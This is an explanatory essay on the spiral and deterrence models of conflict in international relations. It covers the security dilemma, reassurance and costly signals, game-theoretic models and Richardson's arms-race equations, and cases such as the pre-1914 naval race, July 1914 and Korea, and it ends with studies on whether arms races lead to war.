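# Spiral and Deterrence Models of Conflict and the Case for Reassurance

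## Why threats and concessions can both backfire

In international relations, the spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts of how governments get into conflicts that at least one of them wanted to avoid. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared them in a 1976 book. Both start from the question of whether a government should threaten or conciliate a dangerous rival. Threatening here includes arming, punishing and warning of retaliation, while conciliating includes making concessions and promising rewards. Each approach has sometimes kept the peace and sometimes made things worse.

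In his MIT OpenCourseWare notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, Stephen Van Evera sorted the possibilities into four situations, which fit in a small table.

| | Concessions improve the rival's behaviour | Concessions worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats improve the rival's behaviour** | Either policy works | Only threats work |
| **Threats worsen it** | Only concessions work | Neither policy works |

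If either policy works, a government can pick the easier one, and if neither works, it has no good choice. The other two boxes are harder because one policy succeeds and the opposite one does damage. Van Evera thinks governments often face these situations. He gives no count to support this, but it is easy to find governments arguing as if he were right. In April 2024 Israel answered an Iranian attack with a limited strike on an air base near Isfahan. As Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) recounts, many of Israel's allies were relieved because they had feared that heavy retaliation would widen the war. Hardliners in the Israeli cabinet thought the strike was so mild that it would embolden Iran. Each camp believed the other's policy would bring about what it was meant to prevent.

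### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority above states can make laws for them and enforce those laws. An anarchic world may be peaceful for decades, but a state that wrongly trusts a neighbour has no higher authority to turn to for help. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, adds that promises are weak under anarchy even when leaders mean them, because leaders may change their minds and cannot bind their successors.

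Suppose two neighbouring countries both want only to be left alone. The first has a long border and an ageing army, so it buys two hundred tanks. Its leaders know the tanks are for defence, but the generals next door know only that the tanks are now a day's drive from their capital, so they buy three hundred of their own. The first country bought its tanks to become safer, but it now faces three hundred new ones and will probably buy more.

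In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe. John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He had in mind the atomic bomb and a world split into two camps, but he thought the problem was as old as human groups living side by side with no authority above them. Groups seek power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats.

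Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening others. As Jervis points out, a householder can bar the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a better district, and only a burglar has reason to worry. States have fewer measures of that kind. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that the two fleets were not comparable, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to forget that in every quarrel their own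 fleet put German trade and colonies at risk.

The dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and had little fear of revolution at home, so it could wait for a troublemaker on the Continent to show his intentions before acting. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then. Its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, which British leaders rejected. Jervis attributes the difference largely to vulnerability, arguing that Austria, unlike Britain, had to threaten or harm others to protect itself.

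### Two opposite mistakes

According to the spiral model, conflict grows when a state threatens or punishes a rival, mistakenly expecting it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry, and more hostile. The first state then decides that it was too gentle and adds more pressure. In this way, two states with only a minor quarrel can end up at war.

According to the deterrence model, conflict grows when a state makes concessions to an aggressive rival, believing they will satisfy it. The rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe two misperceptions in this process. First, the conceding state misjudges the effect of its concession. Then, when that state finally decides to stand firm, the rival mistakes the new warnings for a bluff and goes too far.

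The two models lead to contradictory advice, even about the same rival. Someone using the spiral model will recommend conciliation as the safer course, while someone using the deterrence model will recommend firmness.

Writers often use "security dilemma" and "spiral model" interchangeably, but Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, prefers to separate them. Leaders may buy tanks knowing that this will frighten their neighbour, because they see no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls that kind of conflict a tragedy, and it can happen without anyone being mistaken. He reserves "spiral model" for conflicts driven by error, which he calls blunders, as when a government believes that threats make other countries docile, or fails to notice that it frightens them. Better knowledge of the rival can correct a blunder but will do little for a tragedy, where the leaders' circumstances have to change.

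### Frightened states, greedy states and what to do about them

Both models can be true, but of different rivals. A security-seeking state would expand or arm only to protect itself. A greedy state wants to expand for other reasons, such as wealth, glory or ideology, even when it is safe. Older writers call the two "status quo" and "revisionist" powers, and formal modelers call them "benign" and "hostile" types. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) states that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state is a harder case because the security dilemma comes into play.

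In an earlier article, Glaser argued that Jervis's two models overlook several kinds of adversary, above all the insecure greedy state, which wants expansion for its own sake and also fears attack. Threats both restrain and provoke such a state, so following either model's advice is risky.

Deterrence, as a policy, means discouraging a rival from some act by threatening a response that would make the act do the rival more harm than good. The deterrence *model* is an account of how conflict arises when concession replaces that policy. A deterrent threat depends on resolve, the willingness to endure the harm of fighting rather than give way. Rivals can't observe resolve directly and infer it from behaviour, so a concession over something small can matter a great deal.

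Appeasement means giving a rival something it demands in the hope of satisfying it. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to let Hitler have the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain thought this would meet Hitler's demands. According to Good Authority, Hitler took the concession as proof that Britain would not fight.

Reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm it. It addresses what the rival fears, whereas appeasement addresses what the rival wants. If a government moves its tanks from the frontier to barracks far inland, the neighbour gains no territory and has no demand met, but it does gain evidence of the government's intentions, because an army bent on invasion would have kept its tanks where they were. One act can both appease and reassure, as when a state hands back a disputed strip of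 land that would also have been a good place to start an attack. Critics of conciliation tend to call such an act simply appeasement. But a state can reassure a rival without conceding any demand, and even large concessions may reassure nobody.

Words alone do little to reassure, since a state planning an attack would also say that it was peaceful. Reassurance therefore tends to rely on costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list some candidates from the literature: cutting military investment, passing up easy chances to expand, and spending on weapons that are mainly good for defence. An expansionist state gives up more by doing these things than a state with no wish to expand. These acts may still endanger the peaceful state by making it easier to attack. Kydd (2000),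 in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

### Two games

Much of the argument about threats and conciliation uses two simple games. In each, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For two rival states, defecting might mean building up arms, and cooperating might mean holding back.

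The first is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. The numbers below are the usual ones, found for example in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each box lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

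If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating (the "sucker's payoff") and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. More trust would not help, since a player who felt certain that the other would cooperate would still prefer to defect. Repetition can help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, when the same players meet repeatedly, each can use its next move to reward or punish the other's last one.

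The second game is the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit will get the rabbit, which he likes less than venison, and the others will get nothing. With the same four numbers, the game looks like this:

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
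| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Swapping only the 5 and the 3 changes the problem. Mutual cooperation is now everyone's first choice, so a player who expects cooperation should cooperate. A player who expects defection should still defect, because 1 beats 0. The hunters can fail to catch the stag simply because each doubts the others. Jervis observes that a hunter who voices his doubts makes this worse, since he gives the others reason to doubt him.

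Officials sometimes reason this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 by W. G. Nicholson about whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only it built, and that Russia would gain a considerable offensive one if only Russia built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He favoured building the railway. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, though by his own reasoning it would have left Britain as safe as if both had built, without the expense.

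In Kydd's model, which Yoder and Haynes tested, a security-seeking state has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and a greedy state has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. "Trust" is the probability a state assigns to the other being a security-seeker.

Suppose a security-seeking state faces a rival that is also security-seeking with probability *p* and otherwise greedy, and that a security-seeking rival will cooperate while a greedy one will defect. With the payoffs of the stag hunt, the state can expect 5*p* if it cooperates, since it gets 5 from a security-seeking rival and 0 from a greedy one. If it defects, it can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above one third, so a state might sensibly hold back from arming even when it thinks the rival is more likely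 greedy than not.

Suppose the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to −4, as it might for a small country that a surprise attack could destroy. Cooperating is then worth 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and *p* has to exceed five sevenths, about 71%, before cooperating is worth the risk. The state is as peaceful as before, and its rival hasn't changed. The numbers are invented, but Jervis puts this effect at the centre of the security dilemma, where the fear of being exploited does more than anything else to drive states apart. He finds it in the American quarrel over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Their disagreement about how bad it would be to come second was enough to produce opposite policies.

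Even 71% trust may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that a peaceful rival will cooperate. The rival makes the same calculation, and if its own trust is 50%, it will arm even if it is peaceful. A state that can foresee this should arm as well.

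## How the two models were set out in the 1970s

For much of the Cold War, Americans disagreed about how likely it was that the Soviet Union wanted only to be safe, a probability like *p* in the stag hunt. One camp favoured more arms and firm diplomacy, and the other favoured conciliation. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls this as the main foreign policy debate of his youth and admits that he leaned towards firmness for many years.

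In chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared the spiral and deterrence models. Spiral theorists argued as if threats generally provoke states, and deterrence theorists as if concessions generally encourage them to demand more. Jervis thought the real disagreement was narrower. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he had already written that the camps were divided by "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions", not by their general views of international relations, their values or their methods of analysis.

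If he was right, a conciliator who became convinced that Moscow meant to conquer Western Europe would start recommending deterrence without changing his mind about anything else. Further case studies of how other states had reacted to threats would do little to reduce the disagreement, since each camp could accept the findings and still deny that the Soviet Union resembled those states. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, quotes the 1976 book's advice that people debating policy should "realize what they are arguing about".

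### Where the spiral model came from

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the state of mind behind a spiral in *History and Human Relations* (1951). A man feels his own fear of a rival keenly but cannot feel the rival's fear of him. He knows he means no harm, so he can't see why the other side should be nervous. Butterfield called this predicament "Hobbesian fear". In an essay for the *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler describe the spiral model as largely an elaboration of Butterfield's idea. John Herz had reached a similar conclusion by starting from anarchy.

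In the early 1960s several American scholars applied this kind of thinking to the Cold War. The psychologist Charles Osgood argued in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that misperception was driving the superpowers' hostility, and proposed GRIT, a plan of small unilateral concessions, to reverse it. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni took a similar view. These writers drew on experimental psychology and on Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races. The political scientist Paul Poast, in an online thread about Jervis's book, quotes Richardson's remark that arms races are what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

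Jervis gave the spiral model its best-known statement, but in 1968 he criticized the people who had developed it. He complained that they offered few historical cases, ignored the many occasions when a state had used power successfully, and applied findings about individuals to whole governments without enough care. His most serious objection was that they assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was acting out of fear, even though the choice between the two policies depended on whether it was.

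### Where the deterrence model came from

Herz also contributed to the other side. In a 1959 book he accepted that the security dilemma could not explain every conflict, citing Nazi Germany, which he thought might have been driven by ambition rather than fear. Many people had drawn a broader lesson from the 1930s, that any concession to a dictator encourages him to demand more. Booth and Wheeler note that this lesson was especially prominent during some phases of the Cold War.

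The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the theory. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he studied how nuclear powers could use the risk of a war that neither wanted. Poast finds the heart of Jervis's deterrence model in this work and expresses it through a third game, Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Swapping the 1 and the 0 in the prisoner's dilemma produces it:

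| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is now the worst result for both players, so a player who is sure that the other will defect should give way. Suppose A thinks that B will stand firm with probability *q*. A can expect 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*, from giving way, and 5(1 − *q*) from standing firm. Standing firm is the better choice as long as *q* is below two thirds, so B wants A to believe that *q* is higher than that. If B makes a concession that lowers A's estimate from 70% to 60%, A now has a reason to stand firm instead of giving way.

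In Chicken, a player who convinces the other that he will defect wins, but in the stag hunt he ruins his own chances, because the other will then defect too. Much of the contradictory advice from the two camps follows from this difference. Someone who thinks the superpowers are playing Chicken will want to look unyielding, while someone who thinks they are in a stag hunt will worry that looking unyielding will lead the other side to defect. Poast matches the spiral model with the prisoner's dilemma, but the stag hunt seems a better fit for two states that would both rather be left alone.

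### The name "deterrence model"

Jervis did not use the phrase "deterrence model". According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, he wrote only of "deterrence", and Van Evera added "model" because the ideas Jervis had grouped together amounted to one. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, gives Jervis's term as "deterrence theory" and warns that the newer label leads people to mistake the model for deterrence theory in general.

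General deterrence theory doesn't specify how greedy the rival is or how it will interpret a concession, but the deterrence model does. In Glaser's summary, the model assumes a very greedy rival that has few interests in common with the defender and knows the defender is no threat to it. The rival reads concessions as weakness and judges the defender's resolve in one dispute by its conduct in others, so yielding over a minor island could invite a challenge over a major ally. A person can believe that nuclear weapons deter a Soviet attack while rejecting most of these assumptions.

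Glaser's summary also suggests that Jervis somewhat overstated his case in 1968. The camps disagreed about whether Moscow was greedy and unafraid, but they also disagreed about whether governments in general judge a state's resolve in one place by its behaviour in another. Under the spiral model, there is little connection between one dispute and the next. A person could therefore change his mind about Soviet aims and still disagree with the other camp about how much harm a small concession would do.

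Jervis later named the models after the two world wars. According to notes on adambrown.info about his article on war and misperception, states in the "World War I" model exaggerate each other's hostility when they could have settled their differences. In the "World War II" model, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight.

### Why Jervis turned to psychology

If the camps disagreed about Soviet intentions, the next question was how people formed their views of those intentions. Anarchy could not explain the disagreement, because it was the same for everyone in Washington. Many specialists at the time assumed that leaders usually saw the world accurately and that their mistakes were random, but Jervis thought the mistakes followed patterns.

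Jervis drew partly on an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise the odd cards, and at first some mistook them for normal ones. Jervis hypothesised that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. He suspected that both leaders and scholars were more likely to keep an old view for too long than to abandon it too easily. If so, a government that has decided its rival is greedy will see almost anything the rival does as confirmation.

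The central error in the spiral model is that a government which knows its own arms are defensive assumes its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. Jervis found an example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the treaty. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed, and said that any nation that felt targeted should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By this reasoning, a Soviet complaint about NATO was strong evidence of aggressive intent.

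But Jervis did not consider every stubborn belief irrational. Osgood had pointed out that Westerners came to distrust a man or a proposal once the Soviets praised it, and he thought this showed emotional consistency taking the place of logic. Jervis replied that anyone who believed the Soviets were aggressive had a logical reason to be suspicious of what they liked. Evidence about intentions is also usually poor. Jervis thought leaders were often like an observer with one eye shut, to whom a golf ball nearby and a basketball farther away can look identical. Even people who turn out to be right may have been no more open-minded than their opponents. Winston Churchill, for example, did not examine each Nazi action afresh to see whether the appeasers could explain it better.

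Telling whether a rival is frightened or greedy is harder than the spiral theorists had supposed. Urging leaders to keep an open mind won't settle the question, because a reasonable person may reach either conclusion from the same evidence.

### When the security dilemma is mild

In his 1978 article, Jervis turned from leaders' beliefs to their circumstances. He used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to ask what would make cooperation more likely, and part of his answer was that states can trust more when misplaced trust would do them less harm. He then combined two further conditions to produce four worlds. The first is whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and the second is whether forces suited to defence look different from forces suited to attack.

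| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | The most dangerous world, in which even security-seeking states behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but security-seeking states may be able to feel safe together |
| **Attacking and defending forces look different** | Little or no dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it | The safest world |

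Jervis put part of the first condition in terms of money. Suppose that fifty cents spent on defence offsets each dollar that a neighbour spends on forces that could attack. If the neighbour spends an extra $100 million, the state can restore its safety with $50 million. If that alarms the neighbour in turn, $25 million will be enough to answer it, and the race soon dies out. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the same exchange runs to $150 million and then $225 million, and keeps growing. (The sums are invented.)

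Who gains by moving first also matters. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought that the attacker had a large advantage, so once war seemed likely, waiting was dangerous. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. Jervis thought that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, Germany and France could both have made themselves safe behind strong defences, and nobody would have had a reason to strike first in 1914. The leaders' mistaken belief did as much damage as a real advantage for the attacker would have done.

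As for the second condition, a state that builds only forts and fixed guns can protect itself without frightening anyone. A greedy state has to buy weapons suited to attack, which gives its neighbours some warning. Critics doubted that anyone could sort weapons into offensive and defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, joked that a weapon's type depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that the lack of a fine line did not rule out clear cases on either side. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker.

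Even forts can help an aggressor, though. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their policies once fortifications in western Germany made it impossible for France to enter German territory. Jervis also conceded that there was no simple way to tell whether attack or defence had the advantage. Leaders had misjudged it before both world wars, and even after studying the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 he couldn't give a firm answer for the conventional weapons of his day. His two conditions are therefore easier to apply to past wars than to future ones.

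He was more confident about nuclear missiles on submarines. In the 1970s these were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and a state would not use them to hunt enemy submarines. Either superpower could therefore add more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. If both relied on such missiles and neither believed in limited nuclear war, each could feel secure at home even while misjudging the other's intentions. In the 1976 chapter, a great deal depended on diagnosing the rival correctly, but a wrong diagnosis would be less dangerous in this situation.

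### Later revisions

In 1985 Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein published *Psychology and Deterrence*, which applied psychology to deterrence. Deterrence theorists generally assumed that a state thinking of attack would weigh the defender's strength and resolve. The book's case studies showed leaders whose own needs had distorted that calculation. In Lebow's account of the Falklands war of 1982, the Argentine junta badly needed a success at home and persuaded itself that Britain would not fight for the islands. Stein found that Egypt's leaders could not accept Israel keeping the land it had taken in 1967, and kept looking for a way to attack it even though it was stronger. These cases show that even a strong defender that means what it says can be attacked. A few failures can't establish how often deterrence fails, however, since a successful threat may leave no crisis to study.

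Jervis's views on psychology changed too. In *Psychology and Security* he regrets that the research he used in 1976 left out emotion. He came to think that people avoid facing painful choices between things they value, and that leaders often can't bear to recognise the harm they have done to others. He also questioned the assumption in both models that rivals are responding to each other. A government preoccupied with its own politics may hardly notice what the other side is doing, in which case neither a threat nor a concession will have its intended effect.

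Jervis told Booth and Wheeler in 2014 that he treated the terms "spiral model" and "security dilemma" as synonyms, so his use of them does not reflect Van Evera's distinction between blunders and tragedies. In his MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Van Evera treats the psychology of leaders as only one possible cause of a spiral, alongside flattering national histories and the belief that other states usually give in when threatened.

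## How fear turns arming into a spiral

In a spiral between two states, A and B, state A arms because it is afraid, and assumes that B can see its aims are peaceful. When B arms in reply, A takes this as proof that B is hostile and arms again, and the cycle repeats.

A's fear may have little to do with anything B has done. States often try to protect themselves by controlling the land around them, and then they have to protect that land too. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new region for Britain to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. Russia could see each new outpost as an advance.

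A may think its peaceful aims are obvious because leaders, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, think too well of their own conduct, blame their harsher acts on circumstances (mainly the rival's behaviour), and assume the rival knows all this. Patriotic schoolbooks add to the problem by leaving out old injuries to a neighbour, so citizens can't see why it fears another. Between the wars, Ramsay MacDonald explained British naval policy to the Japanese by saying that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but Japan still had to worry about what the British navy could do.

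Even if B makes no mistake in arming in reply, A may misinterpret why it did so. Jervis (1988) observes in *War and Misperception* that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they misjudged its motives and seldom consider that they misjudged its situation. In a spiral, A's own army is a large part of B's situation, so A overlooks the explanation it is best placed to know about. A may even conclude that B knows it is in the wrong and is only testing A's nerve, which gives A a reason to arm faster.

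### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* be the amount of arms A has and *y* the amount B has. Then:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow or shrink. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, so a large *k* means that A is easily alarmed. The term *−ax* is the restraining effect of expense and fatigue, which increases with A's own arms. The constant *g* is A's grievance against B. It is positive if A would arm even against an unarmed B, and negative if A feels goodwill. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for B.

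Whether an arms race settles down depends on how strongly each side responds to the other's build-up. A stops building when *ax = ky + g*, so each extra unit of arms in B eventually leads A to add *k/a*. Likewise, if A adds one unit, B eventually adds *l/b*, and A responds to that by adding *kl/ab*. If *kl/ab* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before and both sides' arms level off. The race is therefore stable when *ab* is greater than *kl*. Jervis's neighbours are stable if each can offset a dollar of the other's spending with fifty cents, but not if each needs $1.50.

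Grievances don't appear in this condition, so two states that detest each other can reach a steady, heavily armed standoff if arms are expensive enough, and two states that feel goodwill can arm without limit.

In an unstable pair of states, a small difference in initial arms can decide whether they race or disarm completely. For example, when *k = l* = 2, *a = b* = 1 and *g = h* = −1, both states are easily alarmed but feel goodwill. If they have equal arms, *z*, the equations reduce to *dz/dt = z* − 1, and arms stay constant at *z* = 1. If both start at 1.1, their arms grow slowly at first, but the gap above 1 grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time, so each has about 3 after three units. If both start at 0.9, their arms fall to zero in about 2.3 units.

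When the two sides start out unequal, the outcome depends on their average level of arms, because the gap between them closes quickly. Suppose both stand at 1.1 and A alone cuts to 0.8, which lowers the average to 0.95. A rearms a little while B cuts, and then both decline together. In this model a single unilateral cut can reverse a race, but only because B responds mechanically to the amount of arms it faces. Modeling a greedy B that saw the cut as an opportunity would require different equations.

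Richardson's equations also leave out how A interprets B's reply, since *g* and *h* never change. If a round of suspicion raised both from −1 to −0.5, the tipping point would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the pair that was disarming from a starting level of 0.9 would instead begin an arms race.

Richardson applied the model to the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from about £6 million to £50 million. Plotted against total spending, the increases lie close to a straight line that reaches zero at about £194 million. On Richardson's account that was the tipping point, and the two blocs were just above it in 1909. But five years of budgets give only four increases, and many other curves would fit four points. The figures would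 also look much the same if one bloc had been preparing for conquest and the other trying to keep up.

### Three kinds of spiral

Richardson's equations do not include what the leaders believe, and a remedy has to start with those beliefs. Van Evera separates blunders from tragic spirals, in which nobody is mistaken, and then classifies the blunders by the mistake behind them.

Some governments deliberately threaten other states because they think threats will make them give in. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, the Japanese wartime leader Hideki Tojo and the American general Curtis LeMay. Scholars call siding with a threatening power "bandwagoning" and joining forces against it "balancing". Van Evera thinks states balance more often, and that leaders would threaten less if they learned this.

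The other blunder is to harm a rival's interests without noticing. A government makes this mistake when it doesn't know what the rival cares about, often because it can't imagine that anyone would fear it. When the rival reacts, its hostility seems unprovoked. Van Evera recommends that states study how others see them and stop presenting their own history as better than it was.

His main example is the American advance to the Yalu in 1950. That autumn, American-led United Nations forces drove the North Korean army back over the 38th parallel and kept going towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials mostly took this for a bluff. They knew they had no plan to invade China, and failed to see that Beijing had a vital interest in keeping American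 troops far from the river. Chinese forces attacked in strength in late November and pushed the UN army back south of Seoul.

The historian Chen Jian, working from Chinese sources, has since argued that Mao's aims went beyond a safe border and included a victory that would strengthen the revolution at home. If Chen is right, the Americans still misjudged what the Chinese cared about, but stopping well short of the Yalu might not have kept China out of the war.

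Van Evera also describes a government that bullies a rival because it thinks the rival is cowardly. He expects a slower spiral or none, since the bully knows it is doing harm and the rival's resistance shows that it misjudged the rival. Earlier concessions can create such contempt, so the spiral and deterrence models overlap in this case.

### The naval race and July 1914

Writers on spirals often cite the years before the First World War. Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, expected that Britain would avoid fighting a fleet that could cripple its own, and would have to treat Germany with more respect. Instead, Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and built warships faster. In 1909, amid reports that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, the British government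 ended up committing to eight new battleships, twice as many as the ministers who were worried about the cost had wanted.

The fear on both sides was real. Some Germans remembered the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807 and expected the Royal Navy to destroy their own fleet in harbour before it was finished. The kaiser made a clumsy attempt to calm the British in an interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, claiming that he was building his navy against Japan. In the notes to *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Kydd calls the kaiser's claims in the interview preposterous and says they only made relations worse.

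Still, Tirpitz meant the fleet to put pressure on Britain, not just to defend Germany, so the British were right to feel threatened. His policy fits the misplaced faith in threats that Van Evera describes much better than it fits an innocent build-up that the neighbours misread. Van Evera adds that the kaiser didn't understand how vital it was to Britain that no single power should dominate the Continent. When the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin in 1912 to discuss slowing the naval race, the Germans wanted a promise of British neutrality in return, which would have made that domination easier. Germany then shifted money towards its army, and the race had eased by 1914. It probably contributed to the war mainly by helping to push Britain towards France and Russia.

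July 1914 looks more like the spiral model. After Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia, Russia began preparing its army on 26 July and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so the Russian preparations alarmed Berlin even if the tsar meant them as a precaution. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, classes the early Russian and French steps towards mobilisation as pre-emption, in which a state acts first because it fears the other side will.

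The main reply is that Germany wanted to expand. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had sought dominance in Europe and accepted a general war to get it. He relied partly on a list of war aims that the chancellor's office drew up in September 1914, which included annexations and an economic bloc under German leadership. Critics answered that the fighting had already started by then, and that governments adopt new aims once they are at war. But evidence from before the war also poses a problem for the spiral model. Jervis reports that German leaders believed they faced either "world power or decline", and that in July 1914 they expected Britain to stay neutral and even hoped to keep France and Russia out. They underestimated their rivals' willingness to fight, which is the error in the deterrence model, rather than exaggerating their rivals' hostility, as a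 spiral theorist would expect.

The British had argued about German aims for years. In a 1907 memorandum, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe wrote that Germany was either seeking supremacy or drifting in a way that would be just as dangerous, and that Britain should stand firm in either case. Thomas Sanderson, recently retired as the department's senior official, answered that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a giant sprawled across the globe with gouty fingers and toes, who screams whenever anyone comes near. Crowe's view guided British policy, but Jervis wrote in 1988 that historians still couldn't be sure it was correct. Germany may have been both ambitious and frightened, in which case 1914 supports neither model in its simple form.

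### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have compared many conflicts to see whether arming usually makes war more likely. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was rising before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and classed a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

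Diehl (1983), also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate Wallace's result using major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and could not. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. The political scientist who blogs as svmiller (2025) lists the main complaints against Wallace. Nobody else could check his measure, because he never published it. The measure also multiplied the two countries' growth rates in arms, so it could pick out build-ups by only one side. In an invented example, one power growing at 30% a year and another at 3% would score the same as two powers each growing at about 9.5%. Finally, most of Wallace's wars came from the two world wars, which he had split into separate pairs of countries, so each world war counted many times.

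In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then combined the rival measures and sets of disputes. Whichever she used, disputes were more likely to become wars after an arms race, and removing the doubtful world war pairs made little difference. The svmiller post adds a newer count of confrontations between long-standing rivals, though its author warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished. The table gives one set of results from each researcher.

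| | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| svmiller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found is small enough to be due to chance. The two later differences are too large for that, and they suggest that a dispute after an arms race is roughly two and a half to three times as likely to become a war as one without. Even so, nearly four in five disputes after a build-up stopped short of war, and in the newest data, 180 of the 200 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

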